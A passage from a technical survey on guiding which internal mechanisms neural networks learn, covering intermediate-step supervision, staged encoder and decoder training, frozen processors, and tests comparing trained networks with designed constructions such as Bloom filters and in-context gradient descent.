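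Their network works on graphs (nodes joined by edges) and applies the same layer once for each step of the algorithm. Every node and edge must end each step in one of a few states. Each node receives a message from exactly one neighbour, whereas ordinary attention blends messages from all of them. Numbers such as edge lengths are stored in a separate channel, where the network can only add, keep, increment or pass them on. They affect the states only by helping to determine which neighbour's message a node receives.

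A hard choice among states has no useful gradient, so training begins with a soft mixture and gradually sharpens it. The training targets include the correct state of every node and edge after each step of the original algorithm, called hints. During training the network also receives the correct previous state at each step, so an early mistake cannot affect later steps. The network still has to learn which neighbour to take information from and what to do with the numbers.

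Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained the network on six tasks, including Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths, using graphs with at most 16 nodes. It then scored 100% on every task and every graph size up to 1,600 nodes, across five random seeds. The better of two earlier designs got 84.5% of nodes right on shortest paths at the largest size, but got no graph completely right. Without the discrete states, the new network did no better than these earlier designs.

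Discreteness also makes it possible to prove that the trained network is correct. A node's next state depends only on its current state and one message, and the message depends only on the states of the sender and the edge. With two node states and two edge states, there are at most eight combinations to check. The researcher must also check that the attention layer always uses the numbers to break ties in the intended way. If all these checks pass, the network executes the algorithm correctly on graphs of any size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova ran these checks on their trained networks. Passing them is much stronger evidence about the mechanism than a perfect test score.

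The architecture did not achieve this without the hints. On the simple task of exploring a graph outwards from a starting node, no network trained only on final answers reached a perfect validation score. The best ones used their $k$ states to number the layers around the starting node, which works only up to a distance of about $k$. The discrete design therefore still allowed a different procedure that suited small graphs.

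The design makes the network somewhat less expressive. A node that receives a message from only one neighbour at a time cannot average over all its neighbours in a single step, so the network cannot follow algorithms that require such a step. The hints also train the network to copy the given algorithm, so if that algorithm makes mistakes on certain graphs, a perfect copy will make the same mistakes at every graph size.

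### Learning from a program's trace

Hints require someone to record an algorithm's intermediate states. If the algorithm is written as a program that a compiler can turn into a transformer, the program can generate these states automatically. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language and compiler for writing and compiling such programs. It extends the approach of RASP and Tracr with loops, which it implements by using the same weights in every layer.

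Trace supervision runs the program on each training input and records the value of every variable before and after each layer. In their experiments, Shaw and colleagues compiled the attention weights and trained only the MLP layers, to map the values recorded before each layer to those recorded after it.

They tried three programs for deciding whether a string of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Two of them work from left to right. At each position they take the running result from the left neighbour and flip it if the digit is 1, so "1 0 1" gives 1, 1, 0. One finds the neighbour by its relative position ("one to the left") and the other by its absolute position ("number 7"). The third program counts all the ones in a single layer and then looks up whether the count is odd. All three are correct when compiled. Shaw and colleagues trained on strings of up to 20 digits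 and tested on strings of 21 to 40:

| Program that supplied the trace | Result on longer strings |
|---|---|
| Left to right, relative positions | correct at all lengths |
| Left to right, absolute positions | fails, because training never covered the later positions |
| Count and look up | correct only if the string has no more ones than the training strings had |

The last two rows show how a poor target limits what networks learn. The networks learned what the traces contained, but the traces left out part of what they would need to handle longer strings.

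Every transformer variant tested showed the same pattern as counting and looking up when trained in the ordinary way on inputs and answers. A transformer with shared weights and enough layers can express the relative left-to-right program, but training did not find it. That program needs only 7 rules to fit the training data, compared with 31 for counting, but it needs many more layers. Training seems to have favoured the procedure that needs fewer layers over the one that needs fewer rules. The comparison with trace supervision is not quite even, because the networks trained on traces also had hand-written attention.

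The same gap appeared on SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. An ALTA program solves all of it, using up to 512 layers for the longest examples. Transformers trained in the ordinary way did badly on the hardest test sets, even with 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers.

Shaw and colleagues also found a way to predict some of these failures before training. They call a program minimal for a training set if removing any rule, or any condition from a rule, would change one of its outputs on that set. A program with the rule "23 ones is odd" is not minimal if no training string has 23 ones. A designer can delete the unneeded parts and test what remains on longer inputs. For the three programs above, the stripped-down versions failed in the same places as the networks trained on traces. The stripped-down SCAN program still solved the hardest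 test sets, so the training data there contain enough to determine the rules.

They proved that, for a loss that combines errors on the trace with a penalty on the weights, a program's compiled MLP weights are a strict optimum in each coordinate if and only if the program is minimal. This means that changing any single weight slightly makes the loss worse. It is a weaker property than being a stable end point, because changing two weights together might still lower the loss. The function $x^2 + y^2 - 3xy$, for example, rises from (0, 0) when either variable changes alone but falls when both increase equally. The theorem also does not show that training from other starting weights will reach the program.

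## Training the encoder and the decoder in stages

Intermediate targets control a network's internal values by adding terms to the loss. A designer can also control these values by choosing which part of the network to train first, since the part trained later has to adapt to it.

### Why joint training settles on a code nobody chose

An encoder and decoder normally train together, and the loss depends only on their combined output, so the random starting weights often determine which internal code they learn.

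Suppose that feature $j$ is active with a value of 1, that output $j$ should be 1, and that all outputs are still close to zero. With half the squared error as the loss, the first step of gradient descent changes the encoder's weight from feature $j$ to an active neuron $n$ by about

$\Delta A_{nj} = \eta \, C_{jn}$

Here $C_{jn}$ is the decoder's weight from that neuron to output $j$, and this weight is still random. If it is positive, the neuron starts to respond more strongly to the feature, and the decoder's weight then grows by $\eta$ times the neuron's value. The encoder and decoder thus reinforce a chance property of the starting weights, so the resulting code can depend on the random seed.

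Training can also adapt the encoder and decoder to each other's errors, which is called co-adaptation. For example, the encoder may send a feature too weakly to one neuron because the decoder gives that neuron too much weight. These errors cancel, but either half would do worse if paired with a different encoder or decoder.

Staged training interrupts this process by holding one part still while another learns. There are several schedules:

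| Schedule | What determines the internal code | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze a designed encoder, fit the decoder, then unfreeze | the designer | the code drifts after unfreezing |
| Fit the encoder to target codes first | the designer or an earlier stage of training | the encoder misses some targets |
| Alternate between encoder and decoder | training | the code is still an accident |
| Keep a trained core and fit new ends | the core's earlier training | the new ends use the core in a way it never learned |

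Freezing the encoder makes the decoder's task much easier. Put the hidden codes for all the examples in the columns of a matrix $H$ and the correct outputs in the columns of $Y$. If $HH^\top$ has an inverse, the decoder with the lowest squared error is

$C = YH^\top (HH^\top)^{-1}$

The decoder's starting weights no longer matter if training runs for long enough. But no decoder can restore information that the encoder has discarded, such as the athletes' identities in the subtractive name network.

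### Three features on two neurons

A small example shows what can happen after unfreezing. A network with two ReLU neurons and no biases must reproduce three features. Exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value of 1. The designer gives the features the codewords (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the third feature uses both neurons.

With this encoder frozen, the formula above gives a decoder with the rows (2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, 1/3). Each row produces one output:

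| Active feature | Neurons | Outputs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2/3, −1/3, 1/3) | (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1/3, 2/3, 1/3) | (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | (1/3, 1/3, −1/3) |

All nine errors are 1/3 in size, so the total squared error is 9 × 1/9 = 1. A naive network that reproduces two features perfectly and drops the third also has a total of 1.

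Now the designer unfreezes the encoder. The gradient for a weight into neuron 1 is the sum of the output errors, each multiplied by the decoder's weight from neuron 1 to that output. For feature 1 this is

$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right)\left(-\tfrac{1}{3}\right) + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{3} = 0$

The sums for the other features and for neuron 2 are also zero, so the encoder does not change after unfreezing and keeps the designed code.

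Under squared error, though, nothing holds it there. If the third codeword shrinks from (1, 1) to $(a, a)$ and the decoder adjusts, the total squared error remains exactly 1 for every $a$ down to zero, where the network has become the naive one. A flat valley in the loss connects the two solutions. Weight decay breaks the tie in favour of the wrong one, because the naive network needs smaller weights. In this table, each row uses the least-squares decoder, and the last column allows for scaling one half of the network up and the other down:

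| Third codeword | Total squared error | Total fourth-power error | Smallest sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1/9 | 4.62 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1/4 | 4.08 |
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The fourth power removes this valley. The shared code has a total error of 9 × 1/81 = 1/9, while the naive network still has 1. No network of this kind can have a total error below 1/9, because two neurons cannot bring the total squared error below 1, and nine errors with a given sum of squares have the smallest sum of fourth powers when they are all the same size. The encoder's gradient is still zero, because cubing errors of equal size multiplies them all by the same factor, so the sums that cancelled before still cancel.

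Freezing can thus bring a network to the chosen code, but the loss determines whether it stays there after unfreezing. The transformers that counted letters also kept their solutions after unfreezing. The three-feature network is simpler in that no neuron ever receives a negative total, so its ReLUs have no effect. It stores features in shared neurons but computes nothing nonlinear.

### A hundred features on fifty neurons

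The network in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* needs its ReLUs because it must compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. Each input is zero 98% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so two inputs are active on average. The researchers started from small random weights and trained the encoder and decoder together for 100,000 steps with Adam.

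The network's even treatment of the features did not depend on the exact exponent in the loss. The spread of the error across features (standard deviation divided by mean) was 0.999 for squared error, where the network ignores half the features, but between 0.028 and 0.046 for exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8.

The weights of the encoder trained on the fourth power form two separate groups, one around 0.34 and another, with many more weights, around −0.02. The weights near 0.34 give each feature a codeword of 5 to 7 neurons. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, so the features share the neurons almost equally. An active feature with a positive value switches on the neurons in its codeword, while the small negative weights leave the other neurons off.

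The pseudoinverse of the encoder is the matrix that best undoes it in the least-squares sense. In the three-feature example, the decoder is this pseudoinverse. In the trained network, the decoder is almost a scaled version of it, with a cosine similarity of 0.996. The network also makes every active output too small, with an average slope of 0.81 compared with 1 for a true ReLU. Because codewords overlap, an active feature leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and shrinking all the outputs reduces that leakage.

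To test whether the codewords identify the features, the researchers moved the hidden values that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. Across every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the strongest output was the second feature's in 100% of cases, so the decoder identifies a feature by which neurons are on rather than by their exact values. The swap intervenes on the mechanism, but it is a lenient test. The large encoder weights are all fairly similar, so the transplanted values resemble the ones they replace, and only one feature is active at a time, so nothing else interferes.

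A harder test is to rebuild the network from the description. The researchers kept the codewords but replaced all the encoder's weights with two values, one for neurons in the codeword and one for the rest. They used a pseudoinverse decoder, with a third number to set its scale. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one, compared with about 28 times for the naive network. Because the loss uses the fourth power of the error, the rebuilt network's typical errors were about 3% larger than the trained network's, and the naive network's were 2.3 times as large.

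The researchers also varied the encoder and decoder separately:

| Encoder | Decoder | Loss relative to trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | 1.00 |
| Trained | pseudoinverse, substituted afterwards | 1.15 |
| Trained from the start with a pseudoinverse decoder | pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | trained freely | 1.06 |
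| Trained codewords, all values refitted | pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Designed codewords, even, low overlap | pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Designed codewords, random, low overlap | pseudoinverse | 1.36 |
| Designed codewords, even | pseudoinverse | 1.67 |
| Designed codewords, random | pseudoinverse | 1.90 |

The designed codewords have five neurons each. In an even code, every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. To lower the overlap, a program repeatedly swapped neurons between two codewords and kept each swap unless it increased the sum of the squared overlaps. The fourth power gives the largest overlaps the most weight.

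### What the table says about co-adaptation

Replacing the decoder with a pseudoinverse after training raises the loss by 15%. Training the encoder with a pseudoinverse decoder from the start raises it by only 5%. About two thirds of the 15% increase therefore comes from pairing the encoder with a decoder it wasn't trained with, and the rest comes from the pseudoinverse itself.

Refitting the encoder's values supports this, as it lowers the loss from 1.15 to 1.05 with the same codewords and the same kind of decoder. With a pseudoinverse decoder, the trained encoder does slightly worse than its two-value imitation, which has a loss of 1.13. The fine detail in the trained encoder's weights helps its own decoder but not the pseudoinverse decoder.

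The researchers could explain only part of that detail. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. But the weights vary almost as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to equally many codewords.

This mostly helps a designer, because co-adaptation affects the fine adjustment of the weights, and the choice of codewords hardly matters as long as they are even and overlap little. The two-value encoder with a freely trained decoder, at 1.06, corresponds to the first schedule just before unfreezing. Its codewords came from a trained network, but a designed code did just as well with a pseudoinverse decoder, so a designed code would probably also do well here.

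The researchers did not unfreeze that encoder. The three-feature example suggests that a fourth-power loss would help preserve the encoder's code, but the larger network may behave differently because it has several features active at once and its errors vary in size. They also trained a network with 500 neurons and 1,000 features, which spread its error almost evenly, but they did not check its codewords.

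### Storing facts with an encoder and a decoder

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) splits fact storage into two halves that a designer can construct or train separately. A fact links a key, such as a country, to a value, such as its capital. Each key and value is a list of $d$ numbers. An MLP stores a fact if, given the key, its output has a larger dot product with the correct value than with any other value.

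Their encoder turns each key into a code of $m$ numbers, and their decoder, a single matrix, expands the code into $d$ numbers. A short code saves parameters. The code also has to suit the scoring, which selects the value with the largest dot product with the output, so the encoder can't simply copy the value. Suppose the possible values are 1 and 2, and the correct one is 1. An output of 1 has dot products of 1 and 2 with them, so it selects 2, while an output of −1 has dot products of −1 and −2, so it correctly selects 1.

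For the constructed decoder, Dugan and colleagues compute the output that best separates each value from the others and compress these outputs with a random matrix, which also serves as the decoder. Random compression roughly preserves dot products, so the code length only needs to grow with the logarithm of the number of values.

The constructed encoder is a gated layer, which multiplies two sets of neurons together:

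$\mathrm{enc}(x) = E\left(\sigma(Gx) \odot Ax\right)$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The designer picks the gates $G$ at random and then solves a set of linear equations for $A$. The construction is especially simple when each key has a single 1, at position $i$, and a single −1, at position $j$. A ReLU gate applied directly to the key keeps only the 1, and the designer sets the entry of $A$ in row $i$ and column $j$ to minus the desired number. The two minus signs cancel, so the gated neuron outputs the desired number.

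With $K$ keys and $V$ values, the parameter counts grow as follows, up to a constant factor:

| Method | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Minimum from information theory | $K \log V$ |
| Simple construction without a short code | $dK$ |
| Earlier construction by Nichani and colleagues | $K \log^{12} V$ |
| Dugan and colleagues' construction | $K \log V / \rho^2$ |

$\rho$ measures how easy the values are to tell apart, and the construction needs more parameters when the values are close together. For 4,096 facts and lists of 128 numbers, $dK$ is about 524,000 and $K \log_2 V$ is about 49,000. In experiments, the new construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the earlier one.

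Dugan and colleagues also trained the encoder and the decoder by gradient descent. They first trained the decoder together with the codes, then trained the encoder to minimise the squared distance between its outputs and those codes. Training only the encoder raised the number of facts stored per parameter about threefold, training only the decoder about fourfold, and training both about eightfold.

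Ordinary training of the whole MLP was still more efficient, needing about a twentieth as many parameters as the full construction and about a quarter as many as the version with two trained halves. Co-adaptation could explain some of the remaining gap, but the staged encoder also had a harder task and less training. It had to match every number in its target code, while ordinary training only needed the correct value to score highest. It was trained for 1,000 steps, compared with up to 20,000 for the ordinary MLP.

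The number of parameters needed grows with the number of facts at a similar rate in all the versions. This makes it plausible that ordinary MLPs store facts using the two-part mechanism, but the evidence is based on performance, and a different mechanism could produce the same growth.

Another of their experiments did check whether a network used the part it was given. They froze a fact-storing MLP inside a one-layer transformer and trained the rest to find a key among irrelevant symbols and output its value. The transformer could instead have memorised the facts in its attention weights. To test this, they replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts, without further training. The best transformers gave the new answers more than 99% of the time, so they were getting the facts from the MLP.

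To make this work, Dugan and colleagues removed the transformer's residual connections, gave the transformer and the MLP the same lists for keys and values, and fixed some attention weights so that they passed information on unchanged. MLPs that packed in more facts were harder to use, probably because small changes in their input had larger effects on their output. In a test with sentences about books and their authors, swapping the MLP worked for more than 99% of facts and raised the loss on the other words by at most about 3%.

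### Extra steps for a lagging encoder

Variational autoencoders gave researchers a different reason to separate the two halves. A variational autoencoder learns to generate data such as sentences. Its encoder turns an example $x$ into a probability distribution $q(z|x)$ over codes $z$, and its decoder assigns a probability to the example given a code. Training maximises

$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$

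The first term rewards the decoder for reconstructing the example. KL measures how much two distributions differ, so the second term penalises codes whose distribution differs from a fixed distribution $p(z)$, called the prior. A powerful decoder can predict each word from the words before it without using the code. The encoder can then avoid the penalty by outputting the prior for every example, a failure known as posterior collapse.

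He, Spokoyny and colleagues (2019), in *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders*, traced this failure to the encoder learning too slowly. The same objective can be written as

$\log p(x) - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x)\right)$

where $p(z|x)$ is the distribution over codes that the current decoder implies for the example. At the start of training, neither distribution depends on the example. The decoder then begins to make use of the code, but the encoder still sends nearly the same thing every time. The KL term penalises this mismatch, and the easiest way to remove it is for the decoder to stop using the code.

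Their remedy was to update the encoder until the objective stopped improving, usually 30 to 100 times, before each update of the decoder. They returned to ordinary training once the code no longer gained information about the input, usually within five epochs. On two collections of texts, from Yahoo and Yelp, the results were as follows (a lower loss is better):

| Training | Yahoo loss | Information in code | Yelp loss | Information in code |
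|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder alone, without a code | 328.0 | – | 358.1 | – |
| Ordinary | 329.0 | 0.0 | 358.3 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, KL penalty introduced gradually | 328.6 | 0.0 | 357.9 | 0.0 |
| Extra encoder steps | 328.2 | 3.0 | 356.9 | 2.4 |
| Extra encoder steps, KL penalty introduced gradually | 326.7 | 2.9 | 355.9 | 2.4 |

The schedule prevented collapse in every case, but on Yahoo it beat the decoder alone only when combined with the gradual penalty. Training took about two to four times as long as usual. The number of extra steps also mattered. On Yelp, ten encoder updates per decoder update left only 1.0 in the code.

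He, Spokoyny and colleagues checked their explanation on artificial data with a one-number code. For each of 500 examples, they compared the average code that the encoder sent with the average that the decoder implied. In ordinary training, the decoder's averages spread out while the encoder's stayed near zero, and then the decoder's returned to zero. When the encoder was given extra training steps, the two sets of averages moved together. The experiment tested why the encoder and decoder stop using the code, but not which procedure they run when they do use it, and nobody had chosen a target code.

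*Neighbor Embedding Variational Autoencoder* (2021) points out that extra encoder steps lead to a different minimum even though they leave the objective unchanged. This matters for steering in general because it means the training schedule alone can determine which solution a network reaches.

Training in stages cannot prevent collapse if the loss favours collapse too strongly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, analysed when the collapsed solution is stable and found that collapse occurs when the noise variance assumed by the decoder exceeds the largest variance of the data in any direction. For example, if that largest variance is 4, a model whose decoder assumes a noise variance of 5 will collapse. The designer then has to change the model or the loss.

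Later work also trains in stages. *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy* (2026) trains a variational autoencoder on only 100 examples, starting with reconstruction alone so that the encoder is already using the code when the KL penalty is added. *Entropic Auto-Encoding via Implicit Free-Energy Minimization* (2026) replaces the single encoder with a group of encoders, and the decoder trained on one group guides the next group.

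### Codes for noisy channels

Error-correcting codes add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after noise corrupts it. Jiang and colleagues introduced a learned code, TurboAE, in *Turbo Autoencoder* (2019). Its layout is based on turbo codes, a successful family of hand-designed codes. Three small networks each turn a message of 100 bits into 100 transmitted values, and one of them receives the bits in shuffled order. A larger network decodes the noisy result.

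In each epoch, Jiang and colleagues trained the encoder for 100 steps with the decoder frozen, then the decoder for 500 steps with the encoder frozen. They did this to avoid local optima, and also used different amounts of noise for the two halves. According to *Turbo Autoencoder with a Trainable Interleaver* (2021), TurboAE is about as reliable as turbo codes under ordinary random noise. The review *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026) describes later versions that beat conventional turbo codes in some conditions, but both comparisons measure only performance.

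Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago did look inside. Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, give exact formulas, from their own earlier work, for a version of TurboAE that transmits only two possible values. Apart from the first and last two positions, each transmitted value depends on five neighbouring bits, $u_1$ to $u_5$. The second of the three small networks computes

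$u_1 \oplus u_3 \oplus u_4 \oplus u_5$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or, so the result is 1 when an odd number of these four bits are 1. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, three of the four are 1 and the result is 1. The first network differs from a similar parity rule, based on all five bits, in only 3 of the 32 possible cases. The third combines a parity with a test of whether $u_3$ and $u_5$ are both 0.

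These formulas describe exactly what the encoder computes, which makes them much stronger evidence than its reliability. They do not explain how the encoder's layers carry out the computation or how the decoder works.

Devroye and colleagues also tracked the encoder during training by writing its function as a weighted sum of parities. Parities of single bits dominated at first, and parities of several bits dominated later. In the trained encoders they examined, at most 5 of the 32 parities accounted for 95% of the total squared weight. When they repeated the training four times from the same starting weights, the most important parity stayed the same.

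They then asked whether the alternation was necessary. The loss for bit $U_i$, given the received signal $Y$ and the decoder's estimate $g_i(Y)$, splits into two parts:

$\text{loss}_i = \mathrm{H}(U_i|Y) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(U_i|Y)\,\|\,g_i(Y)\right)\right]$

The first part is the uncertainty about the bit that would remain even with a perfect decoder, so it depends only on the encoder. The second is the extra loss from an imperfect decoder. A designer can therefore, in principle, find the best encoder without training a decoder.

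Devroye and colleagues tried this with 16-bit messages, which are short enough to compute the perfect decoder's answers by brute force. They trained the encoder for 500 steps and then trained a neural decoder for 100-bit messages. Training took 300,500 steps in total, compared with 480,000 for TurboAE, but the result was slightly less reliable when the signal was fairly strong. Their encoder also left more uncertainty than TurboAE's. The short training messages may be the cause, or alternating between encoder and decoder training may have helped TurboAE avoid a local optimum.

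They also tried steering by initialisation, starting the encoder from a parity function, but this did no better than a random start. In a related test with a fixed decoder, they checked lines between pairs of codes made of parities, and the codes were at local minima along every line checked. A parity start may therefore be stable, which helps only if the designer has picked the right parity.

### Keeping a trained core

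*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (Veličković and Blundell, 2021) describes the training schedule that comes closest to preserving a whole algorithm. Its example is finding the fastest route through traffic. Dijkstra's algorithm can do this, but it needs a single number for the length of each road, and compressing noisy traffic data into such numbers loses information.

They therefore propose training a network to imitate the algorithm on artificial graphs. The network has an encoder, a core called the processor, and a decoder. The designer then replaces the encoder and decoder with new ones that accept traffic data and output routes, and trains these on the real task while keeping the processor frozen. Because the processor works on long lists of numbers, the new encoder can give it more information about each road than a single length.

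*Reasoning-Modulated Representations* (2021) says the processor is frozen so that it will "retain its semantics". *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) treats freezing as a way to control how strongly the algorithm influences the new task.

Freezing the processor's weights does not guarantee that it will keep running Dijkstra's algorithm, however. It learned to imitate the algorithm on the codes that its first encoder produced. A new encoder can send it quite different codes, on which the same weights may compute something else. The new decoder can also use information that passed through the processor without being used in the algorithm. A designer could test whether the network still follows the algorithm by changing the value that should represent a road's length and seeing whether the route changes as it would under Dijkstra's algorithm.

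Veličković and Blundell's article sets out the recipe but does not include such a test. They cite *XLVIN* (2020) as an instance of it. XLVIN uses a processor trained on artificial graphs to help an agent plan, and it matched or outperformed suitable baselines, often when there was little data. These results are evidence that the combined network performs usefully, but the procedure inside it could still have changed.

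Xhonneux, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *How to transfer algorithmic reasoning knowledge to learn new algorithms?*, tried something more ambitious, which was to reuse a processor for a different algorithm. They trained it with intermediate steps on one algorithm, then used it to learn a related one from final answers alone. All the training graphs had 20 nodes. This table shows how often the more flexible of their two networks chose the wrong previous node on a path in graphs with 100 nodes:

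| Use of the related algorithm | Dijkstra's algorithm | Most reliable path |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 76.0% |
| Frozen processor | 89.5% | 67.2% |
| Processor trained further | 96.2% | 77.4% |
| Frozen processor plus a new one | 77.9% | 79.1% |
| Both algorithms trained together | 28.2% | 26.7% |

Freezing the processor helped a little in one case, but it more than doubled the error on Dijkstra's algorithm. Adding a new processor alongside the frozen one let the network keep its old knowledge and still learn freely, but it did badly too. Xhonneux and colleagues suggest that the weights for one algorithm are not near a good solution for another. Training both algorithms together with a shared processor worked best here, though their simpler network did better on Dijkstra's algorithm when trained on that algorithm alone.

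Xhonneux and colleagues checked the network's distance estimates as well as its final paths. Without help, the simpler network got about 81% of the previous nodes right in large graphs. Dijkstra's algorithm uses distances to choose those nodes, but the network's distance estimates had an average squared error of about $3 \times 10^{16}$, although no true distance exceeded 51. The researchers concluded that the network had found another way to solve the task.

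This schedule can also fail because of the encoder or decoder. When pre-training on several algorithms did not help, Xhonneux and colleagues noted that the processor might be good but the new encoder unable to learn the code the processor needs. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (2026) makes the same point about the field as a whole, where most work has gone into improving processors, and looks for a way to give the encoder its own training objective.

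## Testing whether the learned mechanism is the intended one

Xhonneux and colleagues could tell that their network was not running Dijkstra's algorithm because its distance estimates were absurd, although most of its paths were right. The difference is harder to detect in other networks. Some tests use only the network's outputs, others compare its weights with a construction, and the strictest change values inside the network as it runs. Stricter tests can rule out more alternative procedures, but they depend more on knowing where in the network to look.

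### Mistakes that give a procedure away

Different procedures that give the same correct answers often fail on different inputs, so a network's mistakes can reveal more about which one it learned than its successes can. For example, the rules extracted from KBANN's promoter network matched the network's correct answers but few of its mistakes.

In *neural networks learn bloom filters*, Alex Gibson describes a small network whose mistakes fit one procedure closely. A Bloom filter is a compact way to store a set. It consists of a row of bits that all start at 0, and fixed rules called hash functions give every possible item a few positions in the row. Adding an item sets its positions to 1. To check whether an item is in the set, a program looks up its positions and answers "yes" if they are all 1. Suppose the set contains "cat", with positions 1, 4 and 9, and "dog", with positions 2, 4 and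 7:

| Item | Positions | Set to 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1, 4, 9 | 3 of 3 | yes |
| bird | 1, 4, 8 | 2 of 3 | no |
| horse | 3, 5, 8 | 0 of 3 | no |
| fish | 2, 7, 9 | 3 of 3 | yes (wrong) |

The filter never misses an item that is in the set. It wrongly reports an item as present, called a false positive, only when the stored items happen to cover all of that item's positions.

Gibson's network receives a few tokens, mixed together with random positive weights, and has to give each of them the same probability and all other tokens none. It has far fewer dimensions than there are tokens. In Gibson's construction, each token has a codeword made of randomly chosen dimensions. Each dimension of the input holds the total weight $x$ of the tokens whose codewords include it. A ReLU neuron and a residual connection then cut this total down to a fixed level $c$:

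$x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - c) = \min(x, c)$

If every token's weight is at least $c$, the result is $c$ in each dimension that some codeword covers and 0 in the others. A token's score is the sum over its own codeword, so the tokens in the input get the highest possible score. A token outside the input gets the same score only if the input tokens' codewords together cover its codeword.

With $m$ dimensions, codewords of size $h$ and $n$ tokens in the input, the chance that a given other token is a false positive is roughly

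$\left[1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{h}{m}\right)^n\right]^h$

With 100 dimensions, a codeword size of 10 and five tokens, the chance of a mistake is about 0.00013. Doubling both the dimensions and the codeword size squares this probability, to about 0.00000002, so a modest increase in width can make mistakes extremely rare.

The trained network made mistakes of this kind. It gave nearly all the probability to the right tokens on most inputs, but noticeably less on a rare, clearly separate group. In the example Gibson analyses, one extra token took an equal share, and the other tokens' codewords covered its codeword completely. Two tokens, each with a single uncovered position, got similar, much smaller shares. A network that spread small errors over the whole vocabulary would not fail like this.

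The weights also fit the construction, since they fall into two groups of values that define a codeword for each token. But Gibson calls the explanation incomplete. It accounts for why false positives are rare, but it predicts more uneven scores for the correct tokens than the network's nearly equal probabilities suggest.

Gibson also says there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters, but *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) reports four attention heads in transformers that test whether a token has appeared before. Their false positives became steadily rarer as the tokens became less similar, which suggests a hash that gives similar items similar codes. Gibson's codewords look random, so similarity between tokens should not affect the false positive rate. The pattern of errors can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of filter. Disabling the heads also impaired processing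 unrelated to repeated tokens, so they have other functions too.

Comparing mistakes cannot distinguish two procedures that fail on the same inputs. It also does not help when the target procedure makes no mistakes, as with either of the name constructions.

### Comparing the weights with a construction

A designer who has constructed weights that implement the intended algorithm can compare them directly with the trained weights. The comparison has to allow for differences that don't affect the output, such as the order of the neurons or how scale is split between layers. In the two-weight product network, (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both return the input unchanged, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), multiplies it by about 1.56. If the designer first rescales both pairs to (1, 1), their average also returns the input unchanged.

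Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, made this kind of comparison for a single linear attention layer. The layer sees $N$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$ of a linear rule and has to predict the answer for a new input $x_{\text{test}}$. One step of gradient descent from zero weights would predict

$\hat{y} = \dfrac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i \,(x_i \cdot x_{\text{test}})$

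Linear attention can compute this exactly, with $x_{\text{test}}$ as the query, the $x_i$ as keys and the $y_i$ as values.

They trained a layer from small random weights on new rules at every step, usually with ten examples of ten numbers each. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best learning rate. They point out that the algorithms could still differ, so they also corrected the trained weights for scale and averaged them with the construction's weights. The averaged network had the same loss.

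Averaging alone can mislead. In the thermometer network, copying the first reading and copying the second are different procedures, but their average also fits the training data perfectly. Von Oswald and colleagues had further evidence, because the two sets of weights looked alike after the scale correction. The layer and the gradient step also got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When the researchers applied each repeatedly, with the steps reduced by the same factor, the loss fell at the same rate.

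Deeper networks fitted the construction less well. Two layers with shared weights did better than two gradient steps, and von Oswald and colleagues had to modify the procedure to match them. The modified version also transforms the inputs at each step:

$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^\top)\,x_j$

Here the columns of $X$ are the example inputs, and the researchers tuned the number $\gamma$. The transformation shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, which lets gradient descent make more even progress. With five separate layers, they had to tune a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for each layer. The predictions then agreed almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss, at least with their simple scale correction. The agreement is weaker evidence because the researchers adjusted the target to fit the network.

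Researchers disagree about whether language models learn from examples in this way. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their results to explain only part of the process. One difference is that language models often change their answers when the examples are reordered, whereas a gradient step adds up the examples, so their order doesn't matter.

### A construction that training did not find

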